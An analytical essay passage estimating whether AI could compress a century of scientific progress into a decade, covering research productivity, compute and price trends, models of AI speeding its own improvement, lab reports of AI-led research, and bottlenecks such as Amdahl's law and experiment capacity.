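Researchers make the easier discoveries first, and those that remain take more work. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this the "fishing out" effect. They draw on the same research to estimate that, across the whole economy, the effective number of researchers rose about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020 while the rate of technological progress stayed roughly constant.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* argues that constant percentage growth is a strange standard for judging whether ideas are harder to find. After 25 doublings, chips were about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so the next doubling added another 32 million times the original density. Measured by the density each researcher added, productivity had risen enormously. The objection is fair as a point about the word "harder", but it makes little difference to this forecast, because MacAskill and Moorhouse define a century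 of progress as a century of percentage growth. On that definition, the 18-fold rise in effort is the relevant fact.

Falling average ability among researchers may explain part of the decline, and Smith cites this effect as a reason for optimism about AI. The estimate of the effect comes from *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024), which found that the share of American workers employed in research had tripled since the 1960s. That growth would lower average ability if the most able people enter research first.

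Ability is hard to observe, so Ekerdt and Wu inferred it from earnings. People who moved out of research earned less than those who stayed, which suggests that people on the margin of the profession were less able than the average researcher. From this and other earnings data, they estimated that average ability in American research fell by 49 per cent between 1960 and 2017. They attribute the fall mainly to the expansion of college education. The estimate assumes that earnings reflect research ability, which is doubtful for academic scientists, whose pay may have little to do with the value of their discoveries.

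A halving of researchers' average ability could explain only part of the semiconductor figures. If it applied equally to chip research, an 18-fold rise in the number of researchers would still raise their total ability about ninefold. But Ekerdt and Wu expect the decline in ability to end once research stops taking a growing share of workers. Separating this temporary decline from the permanent difficulty of finding ideas raises the long-run growth rate that standard models predict by a factor of 1.85.

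MacAskill and Moorhouse, like Smith, conclude that adding AI researchers may bring smaller losses than adding human researchers has, because all copies of a model are equally able.

### From research effort to a century of progress

MacAskill and Moorhouse convert effort into progress using the research production function described earlier, where β represents fishing out and λ represents the waste when many researchers work at once. They set λ at 0.75, so 100 times the effort makes research only about 30 times as fast.

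They measure technology by total factor productivity, the amount an economy produces from a given quantity of labour and equipment. It has grown by roughly 1.25 per cent a year, so a century of progress multiplies it by about 3.5. In the conservative case, they calculate that it would multiply by about 50 within ten years of parity, equivalent to more than 300 years of progress at the old pace. These figures are averages for the whole economy, so a century of progress on this measure could come mostly from computing and mathematics while medicine advanced much less.

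A simplified calculation, not taken from the paper, shows where such large numbers come from. Suppose that AI and human researchers together repeat the next human century exactly, but ten times as fast. At each stage they know as much as people would have known at that stage of the slow century, so discoveries are no harder to make. Making them ten times as fast takes ten times the effort if λ is 1, and a hundred times if λ is 0.5. In general, effort must increase by a factor of 10^(1/λ).

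Human effort would also have grown during that century, by a factor of about 50.5 at 4 per cent a year (1.04^100). The compressed century must therefore end with about 505 times today's effort if λ is 1, or about 5,050 times if λ is 0.5.

If AI effort grew 25-fold a year, it would reach the first level 1.9 years after parity and the second after 2.6 years. If it grew 3-fold a year, reaching them would take 5.7 and 7.8 years. The table below adds up the progress made along the way, because reaching the final level of effort is not quite the same as completing the century's work. It also includes the intermediate growth rate of 8-fold a year and a much lower value of λ.

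| Yearly growth in AI effort | Years from parity to complete a century, λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 times | 2.6 | 3.9 | 6.1 |
| 8 times | 3.8 | 5.6 | 8.6 |
| 3 times | 6.6 | 9.4 | 14.1 |
| 2 times | 9.8 | 13.5 | 19.7 |

The forecast can hold even if research labour grows much more slowly than assumed. If it grows by a factor of 3 a year instead of 25, a century of progress still fits into a decade as long as λ is 0.5 or higher. The forecast fails if growth is slow and the extra workers also add little.

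MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that research effort would need to increase at least 600-fold. Their calculation uses a shortcut, raising effort about 21.5-fold at once and then by 40 per cent a year for ten years. Those ten years produce only a 29-fold rise, whereas a century at 4 per cent produces a 50-fold rise, which would bring the total to about 1,090-fold. The difference is small compared with the growth they expect, and elsewhere they use a round figure of 1,000. They then multiply this by ten to allow for experiments and equipment, which more thinking does not automatically supply.

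Ekerdt and Wu's finding makes the target a little easier to reach. If researchers' average ability kept falling as it did from 1960 to 2017, a century of 4 per cent annual growth in human effort would raise total ability only about 15-fold. With λ at 1, the compressed century would then end with about 155 times today's effort instead of 505. AI would reach that level about four months sooner if its research effort grew 25-fold a year, or about a year sooner if it grew 3-fold a year.

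The assumption that λ stays the same however large the workforce becomes matters much more. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss an alternative, credited to Phil Trammell, in which researchers do the easily divided work first, so each further multiplication of the workforce helps less. The pace of progress then rises with the logarithm of effort, so a ten million-fold increase in effort would raise it only about 13-fold, even if ideas did not get harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that if ideas do get harder to find, the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear.

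Trammell's rule also makes the growth rate matter far more. Under this rule, even a tenfold pace would require about 160,000 times today's effort. After parity, AI effort would grow that much in less than four years at 25 times a year, but would need almost eleven years at 3 times a year.

### Prices, tasks and computing supply

The tenfold fall in price applies to tokens, as measured on a test that small models can now pass. The cost of a completed research task also depends on how many tokens each attempt uses and what share of attempts succeed. If tokens become ten times cheaper but a model writes three times as many before answering, the cost of an attempt falls only 3.3-fold. If half the attempts succeed, each success costs twice as much as a single attempt, plus the cost of finding out which attempts worked.

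Prices for the most capable models have fallen more slowly than MacAskill and Moorhouse's comparison suggests. OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023 at $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, and GPT-5 in August 2025 at $1.25 and $10. The input price fell about 3.8-fold a year and the output price about 2.1-fold, but customers also pay for the long chain of reasoning that GPT-5 often writes. GPT-5 is also much more capable, so the cost of work that GPT-4 could already do fell faster. List prices can be above or below cost, so they are only a rough guide to what a company pays to run its own models.

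The relevant price depends on what the AI researchers are doing. If a model at parity is good enough for most research, developers can keep making it cheaper, and the rapid fall in the price of a fixed ability is the right guide. If each further discovery needs the newest model, the slower fall in price at the frontier is the better guide. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that people tend to use models near the frontier. They take this as a sign that better models are worth more than extra copies, but it also means that people don't use the cheapest tokens for the most valuable work.

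Measurements of task length look more favourable to the forecast. MacAskill and Moorhouse cited METR's finding that the length of machine-learning tasks AI can complete was doubling about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, although METR later lowered its values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. The ability to complete longer tasks may bring parity closer, but it is weak evidence of how quickly the number of AI researchers would grow afterwards, because a system that completes longer tasks may also cost more to run.

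The revenue of AI companies, an indirect measure of computing supply, has at least kept up with the 2025 estimate. OpenAI's finance chief reported annualised revenue of more than $20 billion for 2025, up from $6 billion in 2024. This more than threefold rise is slightly above the range that MacAskill and Moorhouse used. However, revenue can grow faster than the number of chips if a company raises prices or sells a more profitable product.

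Customers may also buy the extra capacity for other purposes. The web version of the paper clarifies that only "some significant fraction" of AI resources has to go to research. The calculation depends on how that fraction changes. If it stayed at one tenth, AI research effort would still grow 25-fold a year, though it would reach parity later. If it halved every year because other uses paid better, research effort would grow only 12.5-fold a year.

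If hardware kept growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in AI research effort would fall to threefold a year only if efficiency improved by about 20 per cent annually, which would be very poor by the standards of recent years. Slow growth becomes more plausible if hardware stops expanding, because all the growth would then have to come from efficiency.

### Whether copies are as useful as different researchers

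MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that research effort grows in line with the number of copies, though they acknowledge in a footnote that this is open to disagreement. A thousand copies of one model may start with the same idea and overlook the same alternative, whereas human researchers differ in their training, interests and mistakes. If so, λ would be lower for copies than for people, and the right-hand column of the table would apply.

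An example in the same paper shows that numbers can be a poor substitute for ability. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the strongest chess player in the world, played a game against "the world". Four world-class players proposed moves, tens of thousands of people analysed them and voted, and Kasparov won. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the game to argue that making AI cleverer could be worth far more than making more of it. If developers can keep raising the ability of each copy, this supports their view that 25 times a year is an underestimate. If they can't, the game is a reason to doubt that millions more copies would add much.

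Some research divides so neatly into separate tasks that variety among researchers hardly matters. OpenAI's agents each studied a different gene in the mouse brain, so a thousand identical agents could do a thousand times the work of one. Copies can also share findings immediately, and a coordinator could assign each one a different hypothesis, which would reduce duplication in a way competing human laboratories rarely do. Lack of variety matters most for problems that nobody yet knows how to divide, where progress depends on one researcher having an idea that the others would not have had.

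Developers can measure this before parity. They could give the same open problem to one copy, then to ten, a hundred and a thousand, and count the distinct, correct ideas each group produced. If a group ten times larger regularly produced about three times as many ideas, λ for that kind of work would be close to 0.5.

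## Whether AI speeds up its own improvement

AI systems that do research would achieve more if each new model were more capable than the last. Some of them could work on improving AI itself. They would look for better algorithms, developers would use those algorithms to train a more capable model, and copies of that model would continue the search. AI companies use the term "recursive self-improvement" for the full version of this loop, in which a model builds its successor without human help.

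AI already speeds up its own improvement in a weak sense, since developers use it to write much of their code. But almost any technology contributes something to its own improvement, so Cunningham and colleagues ask the narrower question of whether AI progress would keep getting faster if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing hardware stayed the same. They call this self-sustaining acceleration.

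### When the loop sustains itself

Their model starts from algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers can train an equally capable model with half the computing power. By one measure, efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year. The training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had fallen 700-fold by 2026.

Better algorithms affect the search for the next ones by two routes. The direct route is the effect of existing knowledge in the research production function, whose strength is 1 − β. The other route runs through AI capability, because more efficient training produces more capable models, and these do better research. Acceleration sustains itself when

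direct effect + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on discovery) > 1

Each effect is an elasticity. The threshold is 1 because the growth rate rises only if the yearly gain grows by a larger percentage than efficiency does. If both double, the growth rate stays the same.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the sum matters. Suppose that the direct effect is 0.5, and that 1 per cent more efficiency makes models 0.5 per cent more capable. If 1 per cent more capability then yields 0.6 per cent more discoveries, the loop through capability adds 0.3 and the sum is 0.8. If it yields 1.4 per cent more discoveries, the loop adds 0.7 and the sum is 1.2. Suppose also that the first doubling of efficiency takes a year in both cases.

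| | Sum of 0.8 | Sum of 1 | Sum of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| Fifth doubling | 1.7 years | 1 year | 7 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3.5 years | 1 year | 3.4 months |
| All ten doublings | 20.2 years | 10 years | 5.8 years |

With a sum of 1.2, each doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings would fit into 7.7 years. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this case, in which capability becomes infinite in a finite time. Some resource would run short before then and bring the sum down. But even if the sum stayed above 1 only temporarily, several years of progress could happen in a few months.

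With a sum of 0.8, progress slows only if companies stop adding chips and staff. AI companies keep adding both, so AI could improve quickly for years without meeting the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. A century of science in a decade doesn't strictly need that acceleration, but without it the forecast depends on investment continuing to grow.

### Estimating the strength of the loop

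To put real numbers into the model, Cunningham and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability together, so the index can be used to compare models tested on different benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), GPT-5 scores 150 and GPT-6 Astra scores 167. One point is a small step, about the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

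The zero on this scale is arbitrary, so it makes no sense to say that one model is 10 per cent more capable than another. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask how much each added point raises the productivity of AI research. They conclude that acceleration would sustain itself if each point raised that productivity by at least 15 per cent.

That threshold comes from three estimates. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year. Research effort at AI companies, counting both staff and hardware for experiments, has also roughly tripled each year, so if that pattern holds, tripling efficiency again requires tripling effort. Comparisons across models suggest that tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to the index (6.5 × ln 3 ≈ 7.1). For the loop to sustain itself, those 7 points would have to triple research productivity with no added staff or hardware. On the model's logarithmic scale,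 this is a gain of 1/6.5, or about 0.15, per index point.

They estimate the actual gain at 9 per cent a point, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have estimated that AI multiplies their output by about four. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent a point, compounded. At that rate, the 7 points from a year's algorithmic progress would raise research productivity about 1.9-fold instead of threefold.

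There are good reasons to think 9 per cent is too high. The staff estimated the fourfold gain themselves, and for a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would give only 2 to 4 per cent a point. AI research also needs hardware. If labour accounts for a third of the input, as one estimate of training costs suggests, making it four times as productive raises total research effort only about 1.6-fold, which would give 3 per cent a point.

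But the figure is also an average over more than a year of rapid change, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last 8 of the 16 points, the recent rate would be 19 per cent a point, well above the threshold.

The threshold is no more certain. Published estimates of algorithmic progress at the frontier range from about 2.5-fold to tenfold a year, partly because some cover only the first stage of training. With nothing else in the calculation changed, the lowest estimate would put the threshold at 18 per cent and the highest would put it at 7 per cent. At 7 per cent, the condition would already hold, since the estimated value is 9 per cent. However, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much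 faster than threefold a year, each unit of it may be achieving less than assumed in the calculation, which would raise the threshold.

The calibration therefore implies that the loop probably fell short on average between early 2025 and mid-2026, but it doesn't show whether the loop falls short now. Cunningham and colleagues call the calibration very rough. The most useful missing measurement is how much more a research team achieves with a new model than with the previous one. An AI company could measure this by giving randomly chosen teams early access to the new model.

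### Bottlenecks and bursts of progress

Elasticities measured today could fall as AI takes on more of the work. Computing power for experiments is an obvious possible bottleneck. About 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. If every promising algorithm needs a large test run, a million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips. Attempts to estimate how far extra thinking can replace such experiments have been inconclusive.

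Some algorithms also help only in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues work through an extreme case in which capability stops rising once hardware stops growing, no matter how good the algorithms become. But they suggest that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected hardware to keep growing, and might look for a different kind if the supply were fixed.

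AI could also improve one part of a system until there is little left to gain from that part. Suppose that two steps each use half the computing in a training run. If AI cuts the computing for one step to almost nothing, total efficiency nearly doubles, but further work on that step then achieves very little. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts in which AI progress accelerates and then stalls until AI can help with the remaining step.

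METR saw something similar on a small scale when it compared how well AI agents and people could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. People's improvements cost roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed. The agents found the easy improvements quickly and cheaply, but found few others once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. The agents' results come from a single run, so the exact point at which their progress levelled off matters less than the pattern.

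### Narrow and broad capabilities

To speed up its own improvement, AI only has to be good at AI research, which is a problem for forecasts about science as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate without the broad ones.

AI could plausibly speed up its own improvement because a computer can check many AI research results quickly. An agent that rewrites training code can run it, time it and try again within minutes. Results in much of mathematics and software are also quick to check, so Cunningham and colleagues think a rapid acceleration in AI progress might solve old mathematical puzzles and transform programming while hardly changing messier fields. In medicine, checking a result may take years.

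Narrow progress could lead to broader progress. An AI system working only to improve its benchmark scores might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, which would help in fields such as biology, where good data are scarce. But the index combines benchmark scores, so a rapid rise in it would be weak evidence that progress had spread beyond the benchmarks.

### What the laboratories measure

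Outsiders know little about how much AI research is already done by AI. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, says the evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Those releases became more detailed during 2026.

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from level 0, with no AI involvement, to level 5, where AI works alone. At level 3, AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of a task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

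Anthropic rated the work using Slack messages and other internal documents, with its own models as raters, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The percentage describes who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If the tasks that Claude leads had once taken 26 per cent of the staff's time and now took none, with everything else unchanged, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Claude's help with the remaining tasks would add to this, but some of the work it leads may be work that nobody would have bothered to do before.

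OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent labour for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than people. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000.

The 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday at OpenAI are not necessarily equivalent to three additional researchers per person, as Jungco (2026) notes in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, because an agent's hour can go on a good experiment, a failed attempt or a repeat of what another agent has done. OpenAI's research labour would have grown about fourfold if an agent-workday were worth as much as a person's, but by only 31 per cent if it were worth a tenth as much. OpenAI says its agents have reached the level of a "research intern" that can complete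 well-defined tasks of a few days. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours.

The fourfold gain in the calibration comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which describes a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, on projects they would have done anyway. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. Its typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

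METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied on a staff survey and concluded that the results provided little evidence, because of the sample size, the framing of the questions and people's difficulty in judging their own speed-up. The question is also ambiguous. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that engineers with AI would produce more code than engineers who worked faster without it, because AI has made code so easy to write. Four times the output may therefore be worth much less than four times the labour.

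Controlled tasks show more clearly what the models can do. After each release, Anthropic asks the new model to make a small training program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The comparison with people is fair because they had the same task. However, the speed-up depends on how slow the original program was, so it doesn't show how much faster real training would become.

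In one test, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible scores. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing. They proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to Anthropic's full-sized models.

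AI models are still weakest at choosing what to work on. Anthropic asked several models what they would have done next at 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. A copy of Claude that could see how each session turned out preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64 per cent of the time, up from 51 per cent for the best model of November 2025. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

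Anthropic argues that good judgement may not be essential for fast progress. It says that great ideas arrive years apart and that most advances come from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. This is a reasonable description of recent AI research, though Anthropic sells Claude. Anthropic also found that its engineers could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it, so reviewing replaced writing as the bottleneck.

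Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 per cent, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). That would be full automation, but not necessarily self-sustaining acceleration. An AI could do all the work of building its successor and still take longer over each generation, if improvements got harder to find faster than the AI got better at finding them. In August 2025, METR asked forecasters about something closer to acceleration, a tripling by 2029 of the growth rate of effective computing (hardware and algorithms combined). The median expert gave it a 20 per cent chance, and the median superforecaster, a person with an unusually good forecasting record, gave it 8 per cent.

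Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that companies also report the share of research spending that goes on capital. This would show whether spending was shifting from people to computers, and companies would find the figure harder to exaggerate than a survey result.

### Whether AI progress has become faster

If AI were already strongly speeding up its own improvement, capabilities should be rising faster than before. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. But that change came ten months before Claude Code existed, so AI coding agents can't have caused it. The pace has been steady since then. It was about 14 points a year from September 2024, according to Epoch AI's September 2026 figures, and about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6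 Astra.

The index had shown no clear second acceleration by September 2026, although AI companies had by then handed most of their coding to AI. This may mean that AI helped less than their staff believed. It could equally mean that discoveries were getting harder and that progress would have slowed without AI. Research gains also take time to appear in the index, because a gain made in August 2026 affects only the models that developers train afterwards.

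METR measures an AI model's capability by its time horizon, the estimated task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A task's length is how long skilled people take to complete it, and the tasks mainly involve software. According to Anthropic, the horizon was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. Anthropic estimates that the horizon has recently doubled about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier.

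But those three models do not show any further acceleration. The increase from 4 to 90 minutes is about four and a half doublings, and the increase from 90 minutes to 12 hours is three. METR's January 2026 table lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes instead of 90, which makes the number of doublings almost equal in the two years. Three models are too few to prove much either way. Newer ones won't help, because METR considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and Mythos Preview had already reached that limit.

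### Whether intelligence stops paying near the human level

Even a strong self-improvement loop would matter little to medicine or physics if being much smarter than the best scientists brought little extra benefit. Amodei expects AI to keep getting smarter but its effect on other sciences to level off, which his critics on LessWrong dispute.

A comment on the LessWrong post *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence* quotes Amodei's interview with Ross Douthat. Amodei accepts that chess and Go leave a great deal of room above the human level. But he thinks the real world "has a lot of limiters", and doubts that a "Machine God" would do much better at problems in biology than 100 million geniuses, since at some point one has to try things and see. He also says that there is a maximum rate at which AI can improve society in a "human and humane way". This remark is partly about what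 people should want, so it can't show what a much more intelligent system could do.

His critics point to the differences between people. Human brains all weigh about three pounds and run on about 20 watts, yet some people achieve vastly more in science than others. They argue that it would be a strange coincidence if extra intelligence stopped helping just above the level of the best scientists. This is a good argument against a limit exactly at the human level, but it doesn't show how much further the benefits go. The great scientists also relied on the instruments and data of their time.

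Another reader went further and argued that since the known laws of physics fit on a postcard, experiments mostly serve to reduce calculation. Others answered that the laws don't describe the starting conditions, so a system that knew all of physics would still have to find out what a dog is before it could say anything useful about one. The reader largely accepted this and agreed that nobody would solve biology by simulating human bodies from fundamental physics, but still expected a superintelligence to need far fewer experiments than people do.

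Amodei's forecast therefore depends on two assumptions. The first is that a system far more intelligent than the best scientists would still need nearly as many rounds of experiments as they would. The second is that it could not make those rounds much shorter within the decade, whether with better instruments, robots or substitutes for animal and human tests. His own essay makes the second assumption harder to defend, because he expects intelligence to find ways around most obstacles eventually, and his forecast requires this to take a long time.

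The critics' view depends on more conditions. AI has to keep improving well past the best humans within the same decade, either through a self-sustaining loop or through continued spending. It has to improve at scientific judgement as well as coding and mathematics, and that better judgement has to reduce the physical work needed. The record up to late 2026 supports continued improvement, but Anthropic's test of choosing next steps suggests that AI still did worse than researchers who were choosing well. There is no direct evidence on whether better judgement would reduce physical work, because no system far above human level exists to test.

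Suppose the best scientists would need six rounds of year-long experiments to develop a treatment. If a far more intelligent system needed five, it would save one year, and Amodei would be right to treat the extra intelligence as a minor factor. If it needed only one, it would finish six times as fast, and his forecast for the decade would be much too low.

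## Research steps that more intelligence cannot shorten

The number of experiments a discovery needs, and the time each one takes, depend partly on things other than intelligence. Amodei lists five, including the speed of the outside world and missing data. Cells and animals take time to grow, so an experiment on them can take weeks or months however cleverly someone designs it. Particle physicists have many ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, unless they could get a bigger accelerator built sooner.

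His example of intrinsic complexity is the motion of three bodies that attract one another, such as three stars. The motion is usually chaotic, so small errors in measuring the starting positions grow exponentially. If an error doubled every day, measuring the positions a thousand times more precisely would extend a forecast by only about ten days.

Amodei's examples of human constraints are nuclear power and supersonic flight, which worked but had much less effect than they could have because of regulation or misplaced fears. The last factor is physical law. Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many transistors per square centimetre before they become unreliable.

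Amodei treats only one of the five limits, physical law, as absolute. Until intelligent systems find ways around the other four, the effect of these limits on a project depends on how much of its time the slow steps take.

### Amdahl's law

The computer designer Gene Amdahl worked out this effect in 1967 for computers with many processors. Suppose that a project takes one unit of time and that AI can do a share p of it s times faster. That share now takes p/s, and the remaining 1 − p takes as long as before. The speed-up S is the old time divided by the new time:

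S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI can speed up 90 per cent of a project, doing that part 10 times faster makes the whole project 5.3 times faster, and doing it 100 times faster makes the whole project 9.2 times faster. Even if that part took no time at all, the project would be only 10 times faster, because the other tenth would still take as long. In Licklider's working diary the share that could be sped up was 85 per cent, which would limit the overall speed-up to about 6.7 times.

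| Share of the time AI can speed up | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | AI infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80 per cent | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90 per cent | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99 per cent | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Once AI is much faster than humans, making it even faster speeds up research only slightly. If AI can speed up 90% of the work (p = 0.9), going from 100 to 1,000 times human speed would raise the overall speed-up from 9.2 to 9.9 times. Keeping AI at 100 times human speed and halving the time taken by the other 10% would raise it to about 17 times. A laboratory with very capable AI would therefore gain more from speeding up its experiments than from improving its AI.

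### Whether the law explains the tenfold forecast

Liang (2026) uses Amdahl's law to explain Amodei's forecast in *The Novelty Bottleneck*. He models a task as a long series of decisions. AI can make the routine ones, but a person has to settle those that are new to the AI. Liang supposes that about 90 per cent of scientific labour is routine work, such as running assays and analysing data, and that the other 10 per cent is insight, with each insight depending on the results of the one before. By Amdahl's law, even if AI did the routine work instantly, research would go at most about ten times faster, which would fit a century of progress into a decade.

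The match is less impressive than it looks, because Liang assumed the 90/10 split and did not measure it. An 80/20 split would limit the overall speed-up to 5 times, and a 95/5 split would limit it to 20. The limit of 10 also assumes that routine work becomes infinitely fast, but the speed-up Liang calls plausible for this work is tenfold. That would make research as a whole only 5.3 times faster, so a century of progress would take 19 years.

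A share of labour also differs from a share of elapsed time, which Amdahl's law requires. Suppose a biologist spends two hours preparing cells, waits 13 days for them to grow, and then spends eight hours analysing them. If machines did all ten hours of work instantly, their share of the labour would be 100 per cent, but the result would arrive only about a day sooner.

Liang deliberately leaves waiting for experiments out of his model, though he says it may be the main bottleneck in fields such as drug discovery. Amodei gives this waiting as one of his main reasons for expecting a tenfold speed-up rather than a hundredfold one. Liang reaches the same number with a nearly opposite account of what is slow. He counts running assays as work that AI can accelerate and treats insight as the bottleneck. But he concedes that an AI thinking 100 times faster than a person could produce a year's worth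 of successive insights in a few days. Amodei defines powerful AI as thinking 10 to 100 times faster than people, so Liang's bottleneck would largely disappear, and only the physical delays would remain.

### What limits the number of projects

Amdahl's law limits how quickly a single project can finish, but not how many projects can run at once. Liang mentions a counterpart, Gustafson's law, which describes using extra processors to solve more problems in the same time.

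The supply of materials, equipment and volunteers limits how many experiments can be run. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) predicts that the cost of producing another hypothesis will approach zero, while the cost of testing it will stay about the same unless someone invests heavily in laboratories. For instance, AI can already predict millions of new crystal structures, but confirming that one exists requires making and measuring it. Some experiments need rare-earth elements, which come from a few suppliers. Others need a particle accelerator or a neutrino detector that takes years to build, and medical trials need volunteers.

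A yeast laboratory at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden has already produced more hypotheses than it tested. Its AI system generated 1,933 hypotheses involving 16 amino acids, according to The Brighter Side News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn*. The researchers chose hypotheses about only five of the amino acids for the robots to test.

Better reasoning still helps when equipment is scarce, because it improves the choice of experiments. Suppose an instrument runs 300 days a year and each experiment occupies it for five days. It can do at most 60 experiments a year, even if scientists propose many more. If AI raises the success rate from one in 20 to one in five, successes rise from 3 to 12 a year. Perfect choices would raise that to 60, and any further increase would require a second instrument or shorter experiments.

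### The ceiling from complements

Economists describe the same limit with a production function in which two inputs are complements. In a simple version, research output depends equally on reasoning and experiments:

output = 1/(0.5/reasoning + 0.5/experiments)

Both inputs start at 1, so output also starts at 1. With ten times the reasoning and no more experiments, output is 1.8. With a hundred times the reasoning it is 1.98, and no amount of reasoning can raise it above 2. These numbers match the first row of the table above because the formula is Amdahl's law with p at 0.5.

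The ceiling depends on how well one input can replace the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which users shift the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. The formula above has an elasticity of 0.5. With an elasticity of 1, output in this example is the square root of the product of reasoning and experiments, and there is no ceiling.

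| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the reasoning | With 100 times | With unlimited reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No ceiling |

Any elasticity of substitution below 1 produces a ceiling, but the ceiling at 0.8 is eight times as high as the one at 0.5, so two economists could agree that reasoning and experiments are complements and still make very different forecasts. The elasticity is uncertain even for AI research, and it is probably harder to estimate for biology or materials science, because fewer experiments in those fields run on computers that record everything.

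The calculation also assumes a fixed number of experiments. If laboratories ran twice as many, the ceiling would also double. If reasoning were abundant, the pace of research would depend mainly on how quickly people and machines could expand the capacity to run experiments.

### What stays scarce when reasoning is cheap

In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026), Nathan DeBardeleben of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States supposes that AI has become better, faster and cheaper than people at nearly all scientific work done on a computer. He names four things that would still be scarce and would hold science back: the selection of questions worth pursuing, physical access to experiments and observations, validation, and institutional choice, meaning the authority to decide what to do and to answer for the outcome.

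He illustrates them with a search for a material that survives an extreme environment. AI agents propose 10,000 compositions, and simulations reduce these to 40. The research programme selects six to make, but there is only enough instrument time to test two. Scientists must then link the measurements to calibration records and each sample's history before they can call a material successful. A project leader may also have to choose between the candidate that would teach researchers most and the one that an urgent programme needs.

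DeBardeleben raises a serious objection to his own list. Selection and validation both involve reasoning, so an AI that makes reasoning easier should make them easier too. He replies that a limit remains wherever a task needs something reasoning can't supply. A model can't use a measurement that nobody has made, and authority and public legitimacy have to come from an institution.

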